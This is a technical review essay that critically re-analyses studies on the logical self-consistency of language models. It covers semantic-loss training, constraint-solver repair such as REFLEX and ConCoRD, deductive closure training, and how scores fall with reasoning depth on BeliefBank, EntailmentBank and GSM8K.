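| negation version | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| implication version | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| combined version | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

F1 combines the share of true statements that a model accepts with the share of its accepted statements that are true. Only about a tenth of the statements in BeliefBank are true, so a model that always answered yes would have an F1 of about 0.18. Implication self-consistency is the share of implications with an accepted antecedent for which the model also accepts the consequent. Negation self-consistency is the share of statements for which the model gives opposite answers to the statement and its negation.

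The combined version did better than the untrained model on all three measures, and better than a model ten times its size. The implication version gave the same answer to a statement and its negation 99 per cent of the time. Its factuality of 0.98 shows that it wasn't always answering yes, at least on BeliefBank. It must have accepted both "an albatross is a bird" and "an albatross is not a bird", and accepted neither "an albatross is a flower" nor "an albatross is not a flower". It had learned which properties go with which subjects, but the word "not" seems to have had no effect on its answers.

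### How strong were the alternatives?

Ordinary fine-tuning did much worse than the semantic loss, but the fine-tuning run appears to have failed. The fine-tuned Llama 2 scored only 0.14 for factuality on the seven training subjects, whose labels it had just seen. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 52 to 117. Unequal amounts of training may have contributed, since one pass through 14,005 rules contains about 13 times as many examples as one pass through 1,072 statements.

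The experiment with Macaw, which has 770 million parameters, gives a better comparison:

| Training data and method | Factuality (F1) | Implication self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Antecedent statements, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Antecedent statements and rules, semantic loss | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 10% of all statements, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.91 | 0.90 |
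| 10% of all statements and rules, semantic loss | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 75% of all statements, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 75% of all statements and rules, semantic loss | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on antecedent statements alone produced a model that labelled almost every statement false. The semantic loss did far better, and also beat ConCoRD, which repairs answers with a constraint solver and scored 0.91 on both measures. The advantage disappeared once ordinary fine-tuning had 75 per cent of the labels. This would be expected if the rules help mainly by supplying missing labels.

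Chain-of-thought prompting had the highest implication self-consistency of the prompting methods, at 0.64. This is the average of 0.74 when the model had to answer "true" or "false" and 0.54 when it had to answer "yes" or "no". But Calanzone and colleagues report limiting replies to four tokens, so unless they lifted the limit for this test, the model had no room to write out its reasoning. The detailed chain-of-thought scores are also identical on the training and test subjects, which would be a remarkable coincidence for two separate sets of statements. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of what written reasoning can do.

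The paper also gives scores for modus tollens, which the table above leaves out. The formulas, as printed, misidentify failures. One of them penalises a model for accepting "not A" when B is false, which is the correct inference. The scores are also hard to reconcile with each other. In all four answer formats, the implication version had a factuality of at least 0.98 and a negation score of at most 0.01. Those two figures nearly determine its answers to the negated statements, so its modus tollens score should hardly vary between formats, but it was 0.07 in two of them and 0.96 in the other two.

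### The depth curves

The three trained versions then went through a test on EntailmentBank without further training. The test used 302 trees containing 805 rules, with a maximum depth of 5. An average tree had 6.57 statements and 2.66 rules, so a rule had about two premises. A model broke a rule if it accepted all the premises and did not accept the conclusion. Calanzone and colleagues averaged the scores over two answer formats:

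| Average of both formats | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| negation version | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| implication version | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| combined version | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

They conclude that the untrained model becomes less consistent as it has to evaluate more implications, and that training on simple rules carries over to unseen trees. Separating the two formats changes the picture. When the prompt asked for "yes" or "no", the scores were:

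| "Yes" or "no" | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| negation version | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| implication version | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| combined version | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

When it asked for "true" or "false", they were:

| "True" or "false" | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
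|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| negation version | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| implication version | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| combined version | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

As depth increases, the untrained model's score falls sharply in the "yes"/"no" format but rises gradually in the other. Both formats use the same statements, rules and model, so the decline cannot be a general effect of depth on Llama 2's beliefs. Even in the "yes"/"no" format, the decline ends by depth 3, and the score then rises. If the scores are cumulative, this later rise means that the model did better on the trees of depth 4 and 5 than on the shallower trees taken together.

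### What the models answered

Each model's answer counts help explain the curves. The last column below shows what a random guesser with the same share of affirmative answers would score if every rule had two premises and the score covered all rules.

| | Yes / true | No / false | Neither | Share yes / true | Score at depth 5 | Random guesser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **"Yes" or "no"** | | | | | | |
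| Llama 2 7B | 1,188 | 6 | 1,441 | 45% | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| negation version | 2,538 | 0 | 97 | 96% | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| implication version | 2,557 | 0 | 78 | 97% | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| combined version | 2,079 | 486 | 70 | 79% | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| **"True" or "false"** | | | | | | |
| Llama 2 7B | 615 | 1,742 | 278 | 23% | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| negation version | 940 | 0 | 1,695 | 36% | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| implication version | 2,441 | 194 | 0 | 93% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
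| combined version | 874 | 1,756 | 5 | 33% | 0.74 | 0.93 |

The untrained model answered "no" only six times in the yes/no format. If only an actual "no" to a rule's conclusion broke the rule, the model could have broken about six of the 805 rules, and its score would have stayed close to 1. The fall to 0.38 must therefore come almost entirely from replies that were neither "yes" nor "no". In a September 2024 preprint, Calanzone and colleagues say they counted any such reply as negative in their BeliefBank tests, and they evidently did the same here. The published version omits the statement about BeliefBank.

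So the steepest part of the average depth curve mostly reflects how often Llama 2 failed to answer in the required form, which is a different problem from contradicting itself. These failures may still be related to depth, since conclusions in deeper trees could be longer or more awkwardly phrased and so lead to more unusable replies, but the paper does not break the replies down by depth.

A simpler explanation for the implication version's flat curve is that the model accepted nearly every statement. It answered yes to 97 per cent of EntailmentBank's statements in one format and true to 93 per cent in the other, and the dataset treats them all as true. Random guessing at the same rates would score 0.97 and 0.94, within 0.03 of the reported 0.99 and 0.97. The test can therefore detect almost no effect of implication training beyond making the model answer yes or true.

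The negation version is a control, because it never trained on implications. In the yes/no format, it answered yes to 96 per cent of the statements, and its curve was identical to the implication version's. In the other format, it gave unusable replies to most of the statements, and its score fell sharply. Its consistency therefore varied with how often it answered yes or gave an unusable reply.

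The implication version may still have identified the science statements as true rather than answering yes blindly, since it distinguished true statements from false ones very well on BeliefBank. The trees contain no false statements with which to check this. The model also had trouble with "not". Two of the five statements in the melting-ice tree are negative: phase changes do not change mass, and the mass of the ice will not change. A model that ignored "not" would accept both, but it would also accept that phase changes do change mass. Its answers would look consistent only because the opposite statements were not tested.

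### Do the scores fit the formula?

Calanzone and colleagues define the score on trees as the number of broken rules divided by the total number of rules, which would make a high score bad. They treat high scores as good, so they presumably meant one minus this fraction. The implication version's results support that reading, because in the true/false format it scored 0.97 and rejected only 194 statements, far too few to break 97 per cent of the rules.

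But the negation version's results rule it out. A score of 0.05 would mean that the model broke 95 per cent of the rules, or about 765. To do so, it would have had to accept roughly 1,600 premises, but it answered "true" only 940 times. The structure of the trees also makes such a score impossible. If a model breaks a rule, it does not accept the rule's conclusion, which is a premise of the next rule up, so it satisfies that next rule vacuously. A model therefore can't break two neighbouring rules, and any tree with more than one rule has at least one that holds.

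If the scores are literally the share of broken rules, 0.05 is quite plausible for the negation version, but the implication version's score is impossible. Both scores would be possible if the divisor were the number of rules whose premises the model accepted, which is what Calanzone and colleagues used on BeliefBank. The negation version would then have accepted the conclusion of only one in 20 of those rules, which is possible but odd, since it accepted 36 per cent of all statements. The published formula and numbers cannot both be right, and the paper does not give enough detail to tell which is wrong.

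Which rules the score covers matters for the other models too. If it covers all rules, the untrained model and the combined version both did worse than random guessers with the same share of affirmative answers. This could happen if the models accepted simple general premises, such as "melting is a kind of phase change", more readily than the specific conclusions drawn from them. If the score covers only rules with accepted premises, a guesser's score equals its share of affirmative answers. The combined version would then score 0.74 against the guesser's 0.33 in the true/false format, and 0.64 against 0.79 in the other.

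### The case for the method

The combined version offers the best evidence that the training does something useful. Its results cannot be due to a habit of saying yes, since it rejected 18 per cent of the EntailmentBank statements in one format and 67 per cent in the other. Its results still varied by no more than two points with depth in either format. Training also cut the number of unusable replies from 1,441 to 70 and from 278 to 5.

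The model trained on the combination of rules also kept its gains on BeliefBank when the answer format changed. Across four formats, including "correct" or "incorrect" and "right" or "wrong", its factuality stayed between 0.73 and 0.80 and its negation score between 0.76 and 0.91. Training seems to have used only two of these formats. The negation version scored almost zero on both measures in the other two, so the combination of rules appears to have taught the model something that depends less on particular words.

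In a further test, Calanzone and colleagues trained Llama 2 on properties of six broad classes, such as dogs, boats and mammals, from the knowledge base ConceptNet. They then asked it about the same properties in 432 narrower categories that the training had not covered. This required a single step of inference, from a class to its members. Factuality rose from 0.21 to 0.72, implication self-consistency from 0.63 to 0.80 and negation self-consistency from 0.26 to 0.42.

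The models are also unlikely to have memorised EntailmentBank's statements from their training on BeliefBank. Calanzone and colleagues compared the two datasets using the model's numerical representations of sentences. Only 2 per cent of the BeliefBank statements had a similarity above 0.90 to any statement in EntailmentBank, though 41 per cent were above 0.80. The researchers warn that such measures may not capture the relevant kind of similarity.

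The combined version's flat curve still gives modest support to the claim that training prevents decay. On average, the combined version scored lower than the untrained model at depths 1 and 2 but 0.06 to 0.09 higher at depths 3 to 5. That advantage comes entirely from the yes/no format, in which the untrained model often failed to answer. In the true/false format, the untrained model did better at every depth from 2 onwards, and its score did not decline with depth.

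If failures were independent, a score of 0.68 per rule, the same at every depth, would also leave about 15 per cent of five-rule sequences without a failure. The paper doesn't give error bars or the number of rules at each depth, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

The preprint said that the depth results should be interpreted with caution because the models' answers varied with the prompt, but the published version omits this warning. A stronger test would add false statements and negations at every depth and report unusable replies separately from rejections.

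### Newer models

Calanzone and colleagues repeated the combined training on Llama 3.1 8B, released a year after Llama 2, and got very similar results on BeliefBank. Factuality rose from 0.45 to 0.73, implication self-consistency from 0.54 to 0.76 and negation self-consistency from 0.42 to 0.80. Before this training, Llama 3.1 was no better on implications than Llama 2 with chain-of-thought prompting. They did not test Llama 3.1 on entailment trees, so we don't know how its consistency changes with inference depth.

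Richardson and colleagues ran sentence-completion tests on several later models, none of which had been trained for chat. The figures below are the percentages of cases in which a model satisfied a rule better than chance.

| | One premise | Two premises | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M parameters | 79.7 | 81.0 | 18.5 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 45.2 | 40.4 | 19.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 68.7 | 52.7 | 23.1 |
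| Llama 3.1, 8B | 50.0 | 35.2 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 82.8 | 76.4 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 64.1 | 56.4 | 20.9 |

In the rule with one premise, "a golden retriever is a dog" implies "a golden retriever is a mammal". The version with two premises adds "every dog is a mammal". Larger models did worse on both because they gave more probability to the specific premise than to the broader conclusion. For Gemma 3, the probability of the conclusion minus that of the premise averaged +0.17 in the smallest model and −0.24 in the largest.

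Richardson and colleagues caution that this does not mean the larger models reason worse. People who write "a golden retriever is a" are more likely to continue with "dog" than with "mammal", and a model that predicts text well will do the same, even if it would say when asked that a golden retriever is both. The low negation scores are harder to explain this way, and they are consistent with Llama 2's trouble with "not". The most recent chat models, when asked directly, score close to the maximum on datasets such as BeliefBank and EntailmentBank, so this kind of training has little room to improve their scores.

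## Repairing a model's beliefs with a constraint solver

Training on logical rules with a semantic loss changes the model itself, so no solver has to run when the model answers a question. A separate program can instead correct the model's answers afterwards, leaving the model as it is. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) introduces a system of this kind, REFLEX, which raised the consistency of a model's beliefs by 8 to 11 percentage points and left the accuracy of its answers almost unchanged.

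### How REFLEX works

REFLEX answers multiple-choice questions by building a belief graph, a network of statements that the model accepts or rejects, joined by the implications between them. It works backwards from the possible answers:

1. It turns each candidate answer into a statement. "Which animal gives live birth? (A) giraffe (B) spider" becomes "giraffes give live birth" and "spiders give live birth".
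2. It asks the model for premises that would together imply each statement. For giraffes, the model offers "mammals give live birth" and "a giraffe is a mammal".
3. It asks the model whether each premise is true and whether the premises imply the statement, and records the model's confidence each time.
4. It adds the negation of every statement and asks about that too.
5. It looks for premises that would imply the new statements, and repeats the process up to a depth limit.
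6. It passes the graph to a solver, which reverses some of the answers.

The depth limit was 5. Adding a negation also counts as a level, so some routes through the graph contain fewer than five inferences.

The solver penalizes each reversal of one of the model's answers and each broken rule, and looks for the truth values with the lowest total penalty. This is a weighted MaxSAT (maximum satisfiability) problem. REFLEX also adds two kinds of rule that do not come from the model: exactly one of a statement and its negation should be true, and exactly one of the candidate answers should be true.

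The penalties come from the model's confidence, c. Because the raw confidences cluster near 0 and 1, Kassner and colleagues rescale them to e^(9(c − 1)) for statements and 1.02 × e^(36(c − 1)) for the implications that the model generates. At a confidence of 0.95, the penalty is 0.64 for reversing an answer but only 0.17 for breaking an implication. An implication therefore has little influence unless the model is almost certain of it.

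### A contradiction two steps from the answer

Suppose the question is whether whales have lungs, and the model answers no. This invented graph has five statements and leaves out the negations:

| Statement | Model's answer | Cost of reversing it |
|---|---|---|
| A whale has lungs | no | 0.3 |
| A whale is a mammal | no | 0.4 |
| Mammals have lungs | yes | 0.9 |
| A whale feeds its young milk | yes | 0.8 |
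| Animals that feed their young milk are mammals | yes | 0.9 |

Under the lungs rule, a whale has lungs if it is a mammal and mammals have lungs. Under the milk rule, a whale is a mammal if it feeds its young milk and animals that do so are mammals. The penalty for breaking either rule is 0.95.

The answer about lungs does not break the lungs rule, which holds vacuously because the model denies that a whale is a mammal. The contradiction is one step further back, where the model accepts both premises of the milk rule and rejects its conclusion. The solver has several ways to deal with this:

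| Change | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Leave every answer alone and break the milk rule | 0.95 |
| Accept that a whale is a mammal and break the lungs rule | 1.35 |
| Accept that a whale is a mammal and that it has lungs | 0.70 |
| Deny that a whale feeds its young milk | 0.80 |
| Deny that animals that feed their young milk are mammals | 0.90 |

None of the 32 combinations of truth values has a penalty below 0.70, so the solver corrects both of the model's mistakes and the final answer becomes yes.

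However, the outcome depends on the model's confidence. If the penalty for reversing the answer about lungs were 0.5 instead of 0.3, the correct repair would have a total penalty of 0.90, and the solver would instead deny that a whale feeds its young milk, because that would have the lowest penalty. Both rules would then hold vacuously. This repair would leave no contradictions in the graph, but it would reduce the number of correct beliefs from three to two out of five.

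### What REFLEX gained

Kassner and colleagues applied REFLEX to Entailer, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters. They used 339 questions from EntailmentBank, 500 from OBQA and 784 from QuaRTz, which is about qualitative relationships. Consistency here means the accepted-antecedent score.

| | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
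| EntailmentBank | 87.0 | 96.1 | 79.4 | 79.9 |
| OBQA | 88.2 | 95.9 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| QuaRTz | 85.7 | 96.6 | 80.2 | 80.0 |

After the repair, REFLEX discards any rules that the new beliefs still break, so the final graph has no contradictions. The scores in the table are below 100, presumably because they include the discarded rules.

Kassner and colleagues did not publish results for different depths. They chose the limit of 5 by tuning on EntailmentBank's development questions, and their only ablation, on the same questions, removed one kind of rule at a time. The model's consistency was 87.5 per cent without REFLEX and 96.1 per cent with it. With REFLEX, it fell to 93.8 per cent without the generated implications, 90.4 per cent without the negation rules, and 95.8 per cent without the rule about candidate answers. Most of the improvement was therefore possible without the chains of implications,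 though the kinds of rule overlap, so their separate contributions do not simply add up.

The researchers also examined 50 EntailmentBank questions that REFLEX got wrong. In about 30 per cent of cases the graph lacked a needed rule, and in another 30 per cent the solver failed to correct a false belief. Invalid rules caused about 10 per cent of the failures. In one of these, the model inferred that some people don't mind not breathing for an hour, because some people don't mind not moving for an hour and breathing is a kind of movement.

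### Earlier repair systems

REFLEX combined ideas from several earlier systems. BeliefBank, which Kassner and colleagues published in 2021, is a repair system as well as a dataset. It stores a model's answers in a memory and reruns a MaxSAT solver as new ones arrive, using rules that people selected and checked by hand. It can also remind the model of relevant earlier answers before asking a new question. After all the questions, the results for the 770-million-parameter Macaw were:

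| | Factuality (F1) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| with reminders | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| with the solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| with both | 86.6 | 97.0 |

The solver improved accuracy much more here than in REFLEX. Macaw accepted about 98 per cent of the true statements, but only 54 per cent of the statements it accepted were true. Many of its mistakes were claims such as "a poodle is a bathroom", which conflict with a lot of correct beliefs. The solver also introduced mistakes. It reversed the model's correct belief that a rat is not a cat, because several weak rules about traits such as catching mice and having a tail together outweighed a strong one.

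*Maieutic Prompting* (Jung, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) removed the need for handwritten rules by having GPT-3 explain why a statement might be true and why it might be false, then explain those explanations in turn. A branch stops when the model gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation. A MaxSAT solver then assigns truth values across the whole tree. On Com2Sense, a set of true/false common-sense questions, accuracy was 61.3 per cent with a maximum depth of 1, 72.5 per cent with 2 and 72.4 per cent with 3. The researchers attribute the plateau to explanations drifting off topic. These figures are rare evidence on the effect of depth, but they measure accuracy rather than consistency.

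*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) describes ConCoRD, which uses a second model to predict whether one answer entails or contradicts another. On BeliefBank's questions, replacing these predictions with the dataset's own rules raised consistency with the rules from 0.920 to 0.934 but lowered the F1 score, which measures the correctness of the beliefs, from 0.914 to 0.862.

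ConCoRD compares answers two at a time, so it cannot directly represent a rule with two premises. Mitchell and colleagues open their paper with the example of a model that answers that a sparrow is a bird and that a bird has feet, but that a sparrow does not have feet. The second model can find a contradiction between two of these answers only if it supplies the missing premise itself.

Entailer, the model that REFLEX later built on, can also search for proofs without a solver. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022) trained it to propose premises for a statement, judge whether the premises are true and judge whether the inference is valid. A proof's score is the product of the premises' scores and the inference's score. The system extends a proof only if doing so supports a premise more strongly than the model's direct answer does, and it picks the candidate answer with the best proof.

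Allowing proofs of up to three levels instead of one did not significantly change Entailer's accuracy, even though 338 of its 500 proofs on OBQA then had more than one level. The average time for a question with four options rose from about 80 seconds to 360.

### Probabilities instead of reversals

A MaxSAT solver has to label every statement true or false, and it treats the model's confidence as a fair measure of how likely each answer is to be right. In *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead treat that confidence as noisy evidence about whether a statement is true. Their method builds a tree of related statements and calculates the probability that the original statement is true, given the model's confidence in all of them.

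To do this, they first measured how informative the confidence scores were. GPT-3.5 gave a score of at least 0.9 to 65 per cent of true statements and 32 per cent of false ones. If a statement is equally likely to be true or false beforehand, a score of at least 0.9 therefore makes it only 0.65 ÷ (0.65 + 0.32) = 67 per cent likely to be true.

Now suppose the model also gives 0.95 to another statement that contradicts it. If the original is true, the contradicting statement must be false, and a false statement gets such a score 32 per cent of the time. If the original is false, the method assumes that the other statement is equally likely to be true or false, so the chance of a high score is the average of 65 and 32 per cent, or 48.5 per cent. The probability of the original falls to

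(0.65 × 0.32) ÷ (0.65 × 0.32 + 0.32 × 0.485) = 57 per cent

A second contradicting statement with the same score would reduce it to 47 per cent. The calculation treats the two as separate pieces of evidence, which may overstate their weight if both come from the same misunderstanding.

Hou and colleagues tested how well the method detects false statements in text written by language models. They report an improvement of 3 to 9 per cent over the best alternatives on two datasets, FELM-Science and FactCheckGPT. Their detailed scores show differences of 0 to 6.6 points, depending on the dataset, model and measure. On generated biographies, an existing method that compares repeated answers ranked true and false statements more reliably. They limited the trees to a depth of 2 throughout and did not measure whether the resulting beliefs are more consistent.

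### Asking about the opposite

In *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe a method that uses only the relation between a statement and its negation. They gave models a set of premises and asked whether a conclusion was true, false or unknown, then asked the same about its negation. If the conclusion is true, its negation must be false, and if one is unknown, so is the other.

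The method accepts the two answers if they agree and are not both "unknown". If either is "unknown", the method prompts the model to look again and name the missing premise. A definite answer to one question then settles the other. If both answers remain "unknown", the method prompts the model for a yes or no on whether the premises imply each side. If the model gives two definite answers that conflict, a further prompt has the model, rather than a solver, choose between them.

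The researchers tested this on 204 problems from FOLIO, a dataset of logic problems, with premises and conclusions written as formulas:

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with one question | 63.7% | 42.2% |
| Accuracy with the method | 68.1% | 49.0% |
| Wrongly "unknown", one question | 41.5% | 72.6% |
| Wrongly "unknown", with the method | 36.3% | 53.3% |
| Average model calls | 4.36 | 4.91 |

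The "wrongly unknown" rows cover only the problems that the premises settle. On the problems they do not settle, Claude wrongly gave a definite answer 21 times with the method and 13 times without it. The researchers did not let the models write out their reasoning, so the scores understate what the models can do. They also did not compare the method with asking the original question four or five times. Because the method links only a statement and its negation, it does not check consistency along a chain of implications.

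### Training on the repaired beliefs

These methods need extra model calls for every question. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) instead does the repair during training. A model writes some initial statements, then generates implications and contradictions of each one. The method finds the most probable set of truth values that is consistent with these relations and fine-tunes the model on the result.

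Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to an initial statement, 0.2 to an implication of that statement and 0.9 to a contradiction of it. If the initial statement is true, the implication must be true and the contradiction false, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.012. If the initial statement is false, the other two can take their most probable values, giving 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.288. The method therefore labels the initial statement false, although the model gave it a probability above 0.5.

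On CREAK, a dataset of claims about people and things, this training raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B from 71.7 to 83.5 per cent without human labels. Without the step that selects a consistent set, accuracy was 77.5 per cent. Training only on the initial statements that the model rated as probable gave 80.0 per cent, not significantly worse than the full method. The full method also reduced how often the model accepted both claims in a contradictory pair, from 34.4 to 19.2 per cent of 250 pairs.

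Akyürek and colleagues also compared training a model with repairing its beliefs when it answers. The best trained version, which started from the unlabelled test claims, reached 85.5 per cent, while building a graph for each claim without training gave 77.7 per cent.

In a further test, the researchers taught the model new facts and asked it questions that required combining them with other knowledge. With ten new facts, the model answered 0.7 per cent of the questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning and 41.7 per cent after the best version of Deductive Closure Training. With 1,000 new facts, the scores were 4.1 and 15.4 per cent. The method generated only one layer of implications, and the researchers did not break the scores down by number of inference steps.

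### What a solver can promise

A solver can guarantee that the beliefs within a graph obey the rules the solver keeps. But REFLEX builds a separate graph for each question, so it may label "a whale is a mammal" true in one graph and false in the next. It also leaves the underlying model unchanged, so anyone who asks the model directly gets the original answer. Kassner and colleagues suggest future work on a permanent graph shared between questions, much like the memory in BeliefBank.

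*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to check whether a model's answers to different questions are consistent. A program adds each new answer to a running set of logical constraints and uses a solver to check whether all the constraints can hold together. If they can't, the solver identifies a group of answers that conflict with each other or with the original problem, but it does not determine which answer is wrong.

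Even with valid rules, a solver may reject a true belief because the model misjudges what follows from it. Suppose a model gives a true statement a probability of 0.9 and judges ten of its implications. It correctly accepts seven, giving each a probability of 0.7, and wrongly rejects the other three, giving each a probability of 0.3. Under the selection rule in Deductive Closure Training, keeping the original statement requires accepting all ten implications. Rejecting it lets the model keep all its other answers and is about 1.4 times as probable. The seven correct answers don't affect this comparison, because they are equally compatible with the statement being false.

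Mitchell and colleagues noticed this problem in ConCoRD and changed the scoring to favour cases where a belief and its implication are both true, which improved the results. Similarly, BeliefBank has reverse rules so that the solver cannot satisfy every rule by calling everything false. For example, if something has a tail, it should be a dog, a cat or another animal with a tail.

### Costs and errors in deeper graphs

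Deeper graphs can provide more evidence for or against an answer, but they also contain many more statements and rules. The table below shows how a full tree grows if every rule has two premises. The last column assumes that each rule has a 95 per cent chance of being valid, independently of the others.

| Depth | Statements | Rules | Chance that every rule is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 95% |
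| 3 | 15 | 7 | 70% |
| 5 | 63 | 31 | 20% |

The real error rate may be higher. People judged that the conclusion clearly followed in just over 70 per cent of Entailer's one-step proofs of correct answers. An invalid rule does not always change the final answer, because a solver can violate the rule if enough other beliefs conflict with it. REFLEX also gives less weight to rules at the edge of the graph, whose premises have no further support.

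Generating the graph takes far longer than solving it. The solver takes less than a millisecond, but each call to the model takes about two seconds. Kassner and colleagues report more than 350 nodes per question in one place and about 600 in another, and 600 calls in a row would take 20 minutes. Running the calls for each level in parallel would cut this to about ten seconds, but the total computation would be the same.

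None of these studies reports consistency separately at each depth, so it is unclear whether repair prevents consistency from falling with depth or mainly removes contradictions close to the answer. Researchers could test this by building REFLEX graphs with depth limits from 1 to 5 and counting the broken rules at each level before and after repair. They would also need people to check the generated rules, because a solver that enforces invalid rules can raise the consistency score while making the model's beliefs worse.

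## Arithmetic word problems scored hop by hop

Each step in solving an arithmetic word problem produces a number, so a program can check a model's work at each depth separately. Pandey, Dubey and colleagues did this in *DEDUCE* (2025), using GSM8K, a dataset of about 8,500 grade-school problems. All six models in their main experiment were 4 to 26 percentage points less accurate five steps ahead than one step ahead. However, arithmetic slips may account for much of this decline, and there is only weak evidence that memorisation hides the decline on the original problems.

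### How DeduCE works

In one GSM8K problem, James writes a 3-page letter to 2 friends twice a week, and the question is how many pages he writes in a year. The solution has three steps: 3 × 2 = 6 pages each time, 6 × 2 = 12 pages a week, and 12 × 52 = 624 pages a year. The DeduCE method turns such a problem into a test as follows:

1. The model under test solves the original problem step by step.
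2. Llama 3 70B replaces the numbers in the question and the solution with named placeholders, and writes code that calculates each step.
3. A program checks that the code runs, reproduces the values in the model's solution and reaches the correct answer. It discards any problem that fails a check.
4. The program picks new numbers and runs the code to find the correct value at every step. It makes ten altered versions of each problem.
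5. The model receives an altered question, with the first k steps of the correct solution already written at the start of its reply, and continues from there.
6. Llama 3 70B picks out the values in the continuation, and a program compares them with the correct ones.

In one altered version, James writes a 36-page letter to 71 friends 32 times a week. The correct values are 2,556 pages each time, 81,792 a week and 4,253,184 a year. If the model receives the first value (k = 1), the weekly total is one hop away and the yearly total is two hops away.

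Deductive consistency, written DedCons(k, l), is the share of problems in which the model gives the correct value l hops after the k supplied steps. The published formula counts hops from zero, but this report counts from one, as the published results do. An ideal reasoner would score 1 for every k and l.

Despite its name, DedCons measures agreement with reference values, not logical self-consistency. In another altered problem, Llama 3 8B correctly calculated that Max had 1,136 model trains, then doubled this to 2,268 instead of 2,272. It added 1,136 and 2,268 to get 3,404, the correct sum of its own figures. DedCons would still count this as a second mistake because the reference value is 3,408.

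DedCons can also penalise a model for solving a problem by a route that skips one of the reference values. Pandey and colleagues therefore report *coverage*, which they describe as the share of the reference solution's quantities that the model also works out. It was 97 to 99 per cent for all six models, which suggests that such routes explain little of the decline. However, the printed formula divides by the number of quantities in the model's own solution, so a reply containing only one quantity would have perfect coverage if that quantity matched the reference.

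### Calculating the decay

To summarise a depth curve in one number, Pandey and colleagues average the scores over k, fit a straight line and reverse the sign of its slope. They call the result *decay*. The formula rescales the hops to run from 0 to 1, as in this invented series:

| Hop | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Score | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

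The average position is 0.5. The slope is the sum of (position − 0.5) × score, divided by the sum of (position − 0.5)²:

(−0.5 × 0.90 − 0.25 × 0.86 + 0.25 × 0.78 + 0.5 × 0.70) ÷ 0.625 = −0.12 ÷ 0.625 = −0.192

The decay is 0.192, so the fitted line falls by about 19 percentage points between the first hop and the fifth.

The published decays for GSM8K are 25% larger than this formula gives. They match a calculation in which the positions run from 0.2 to 1, which would make the decay in the example 0.24. The published decays for a second, synthetic dataset are much smaller and seem to be the loss per hop, so readers cannot compare decays between the two datasets.

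A straight line also fits some accuracy curves poorly. On *GSM-Infinite* (2025), a benchmark of synthetic problems with adjustable numbers of operations, accuracy usually stays high at first, then drops sharply and levels off near zero. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), GPT-4o mini solved every chain of up to four algebra steps and none with five or more, so its decay would be zero over four steps and 0.8 over five.

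### Results on altered problems

The table gives the scores on altered GSM8K problems as percentages. The last column shows what each model would score at the fifth hop if its errors compounded and each step had the same independent chance of failing as the first hop.

| | Hop 1 | Hop 5 | Fall in points | Hop 5 with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 76.3 | 49.9 | 26.4 | 25.8 |
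| Phi-3.5 | 85.6 | 66.2 | 19.5 | 46.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0 | 70.8 | 18.2 | 55.8 |
| Phi-4 | 89.1 | 76.1 | 13.0 | 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 93.7 | 83.2 | 10.5 | 72.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 88.4 | 84.1 | 4.3 | 54.1 |

Pandey and colleagues summarise the fall as 15 to 30 per cent, but only three of the six models lost between 15 and 30 points.

Every model did much better at the fifth hop than it would have if its errors were independent. The curves therefore give no sign that later steps are harder than earlier ones. Mistakes may cluster in a few difficult problems, and a later value does not always depend on every earlier one.

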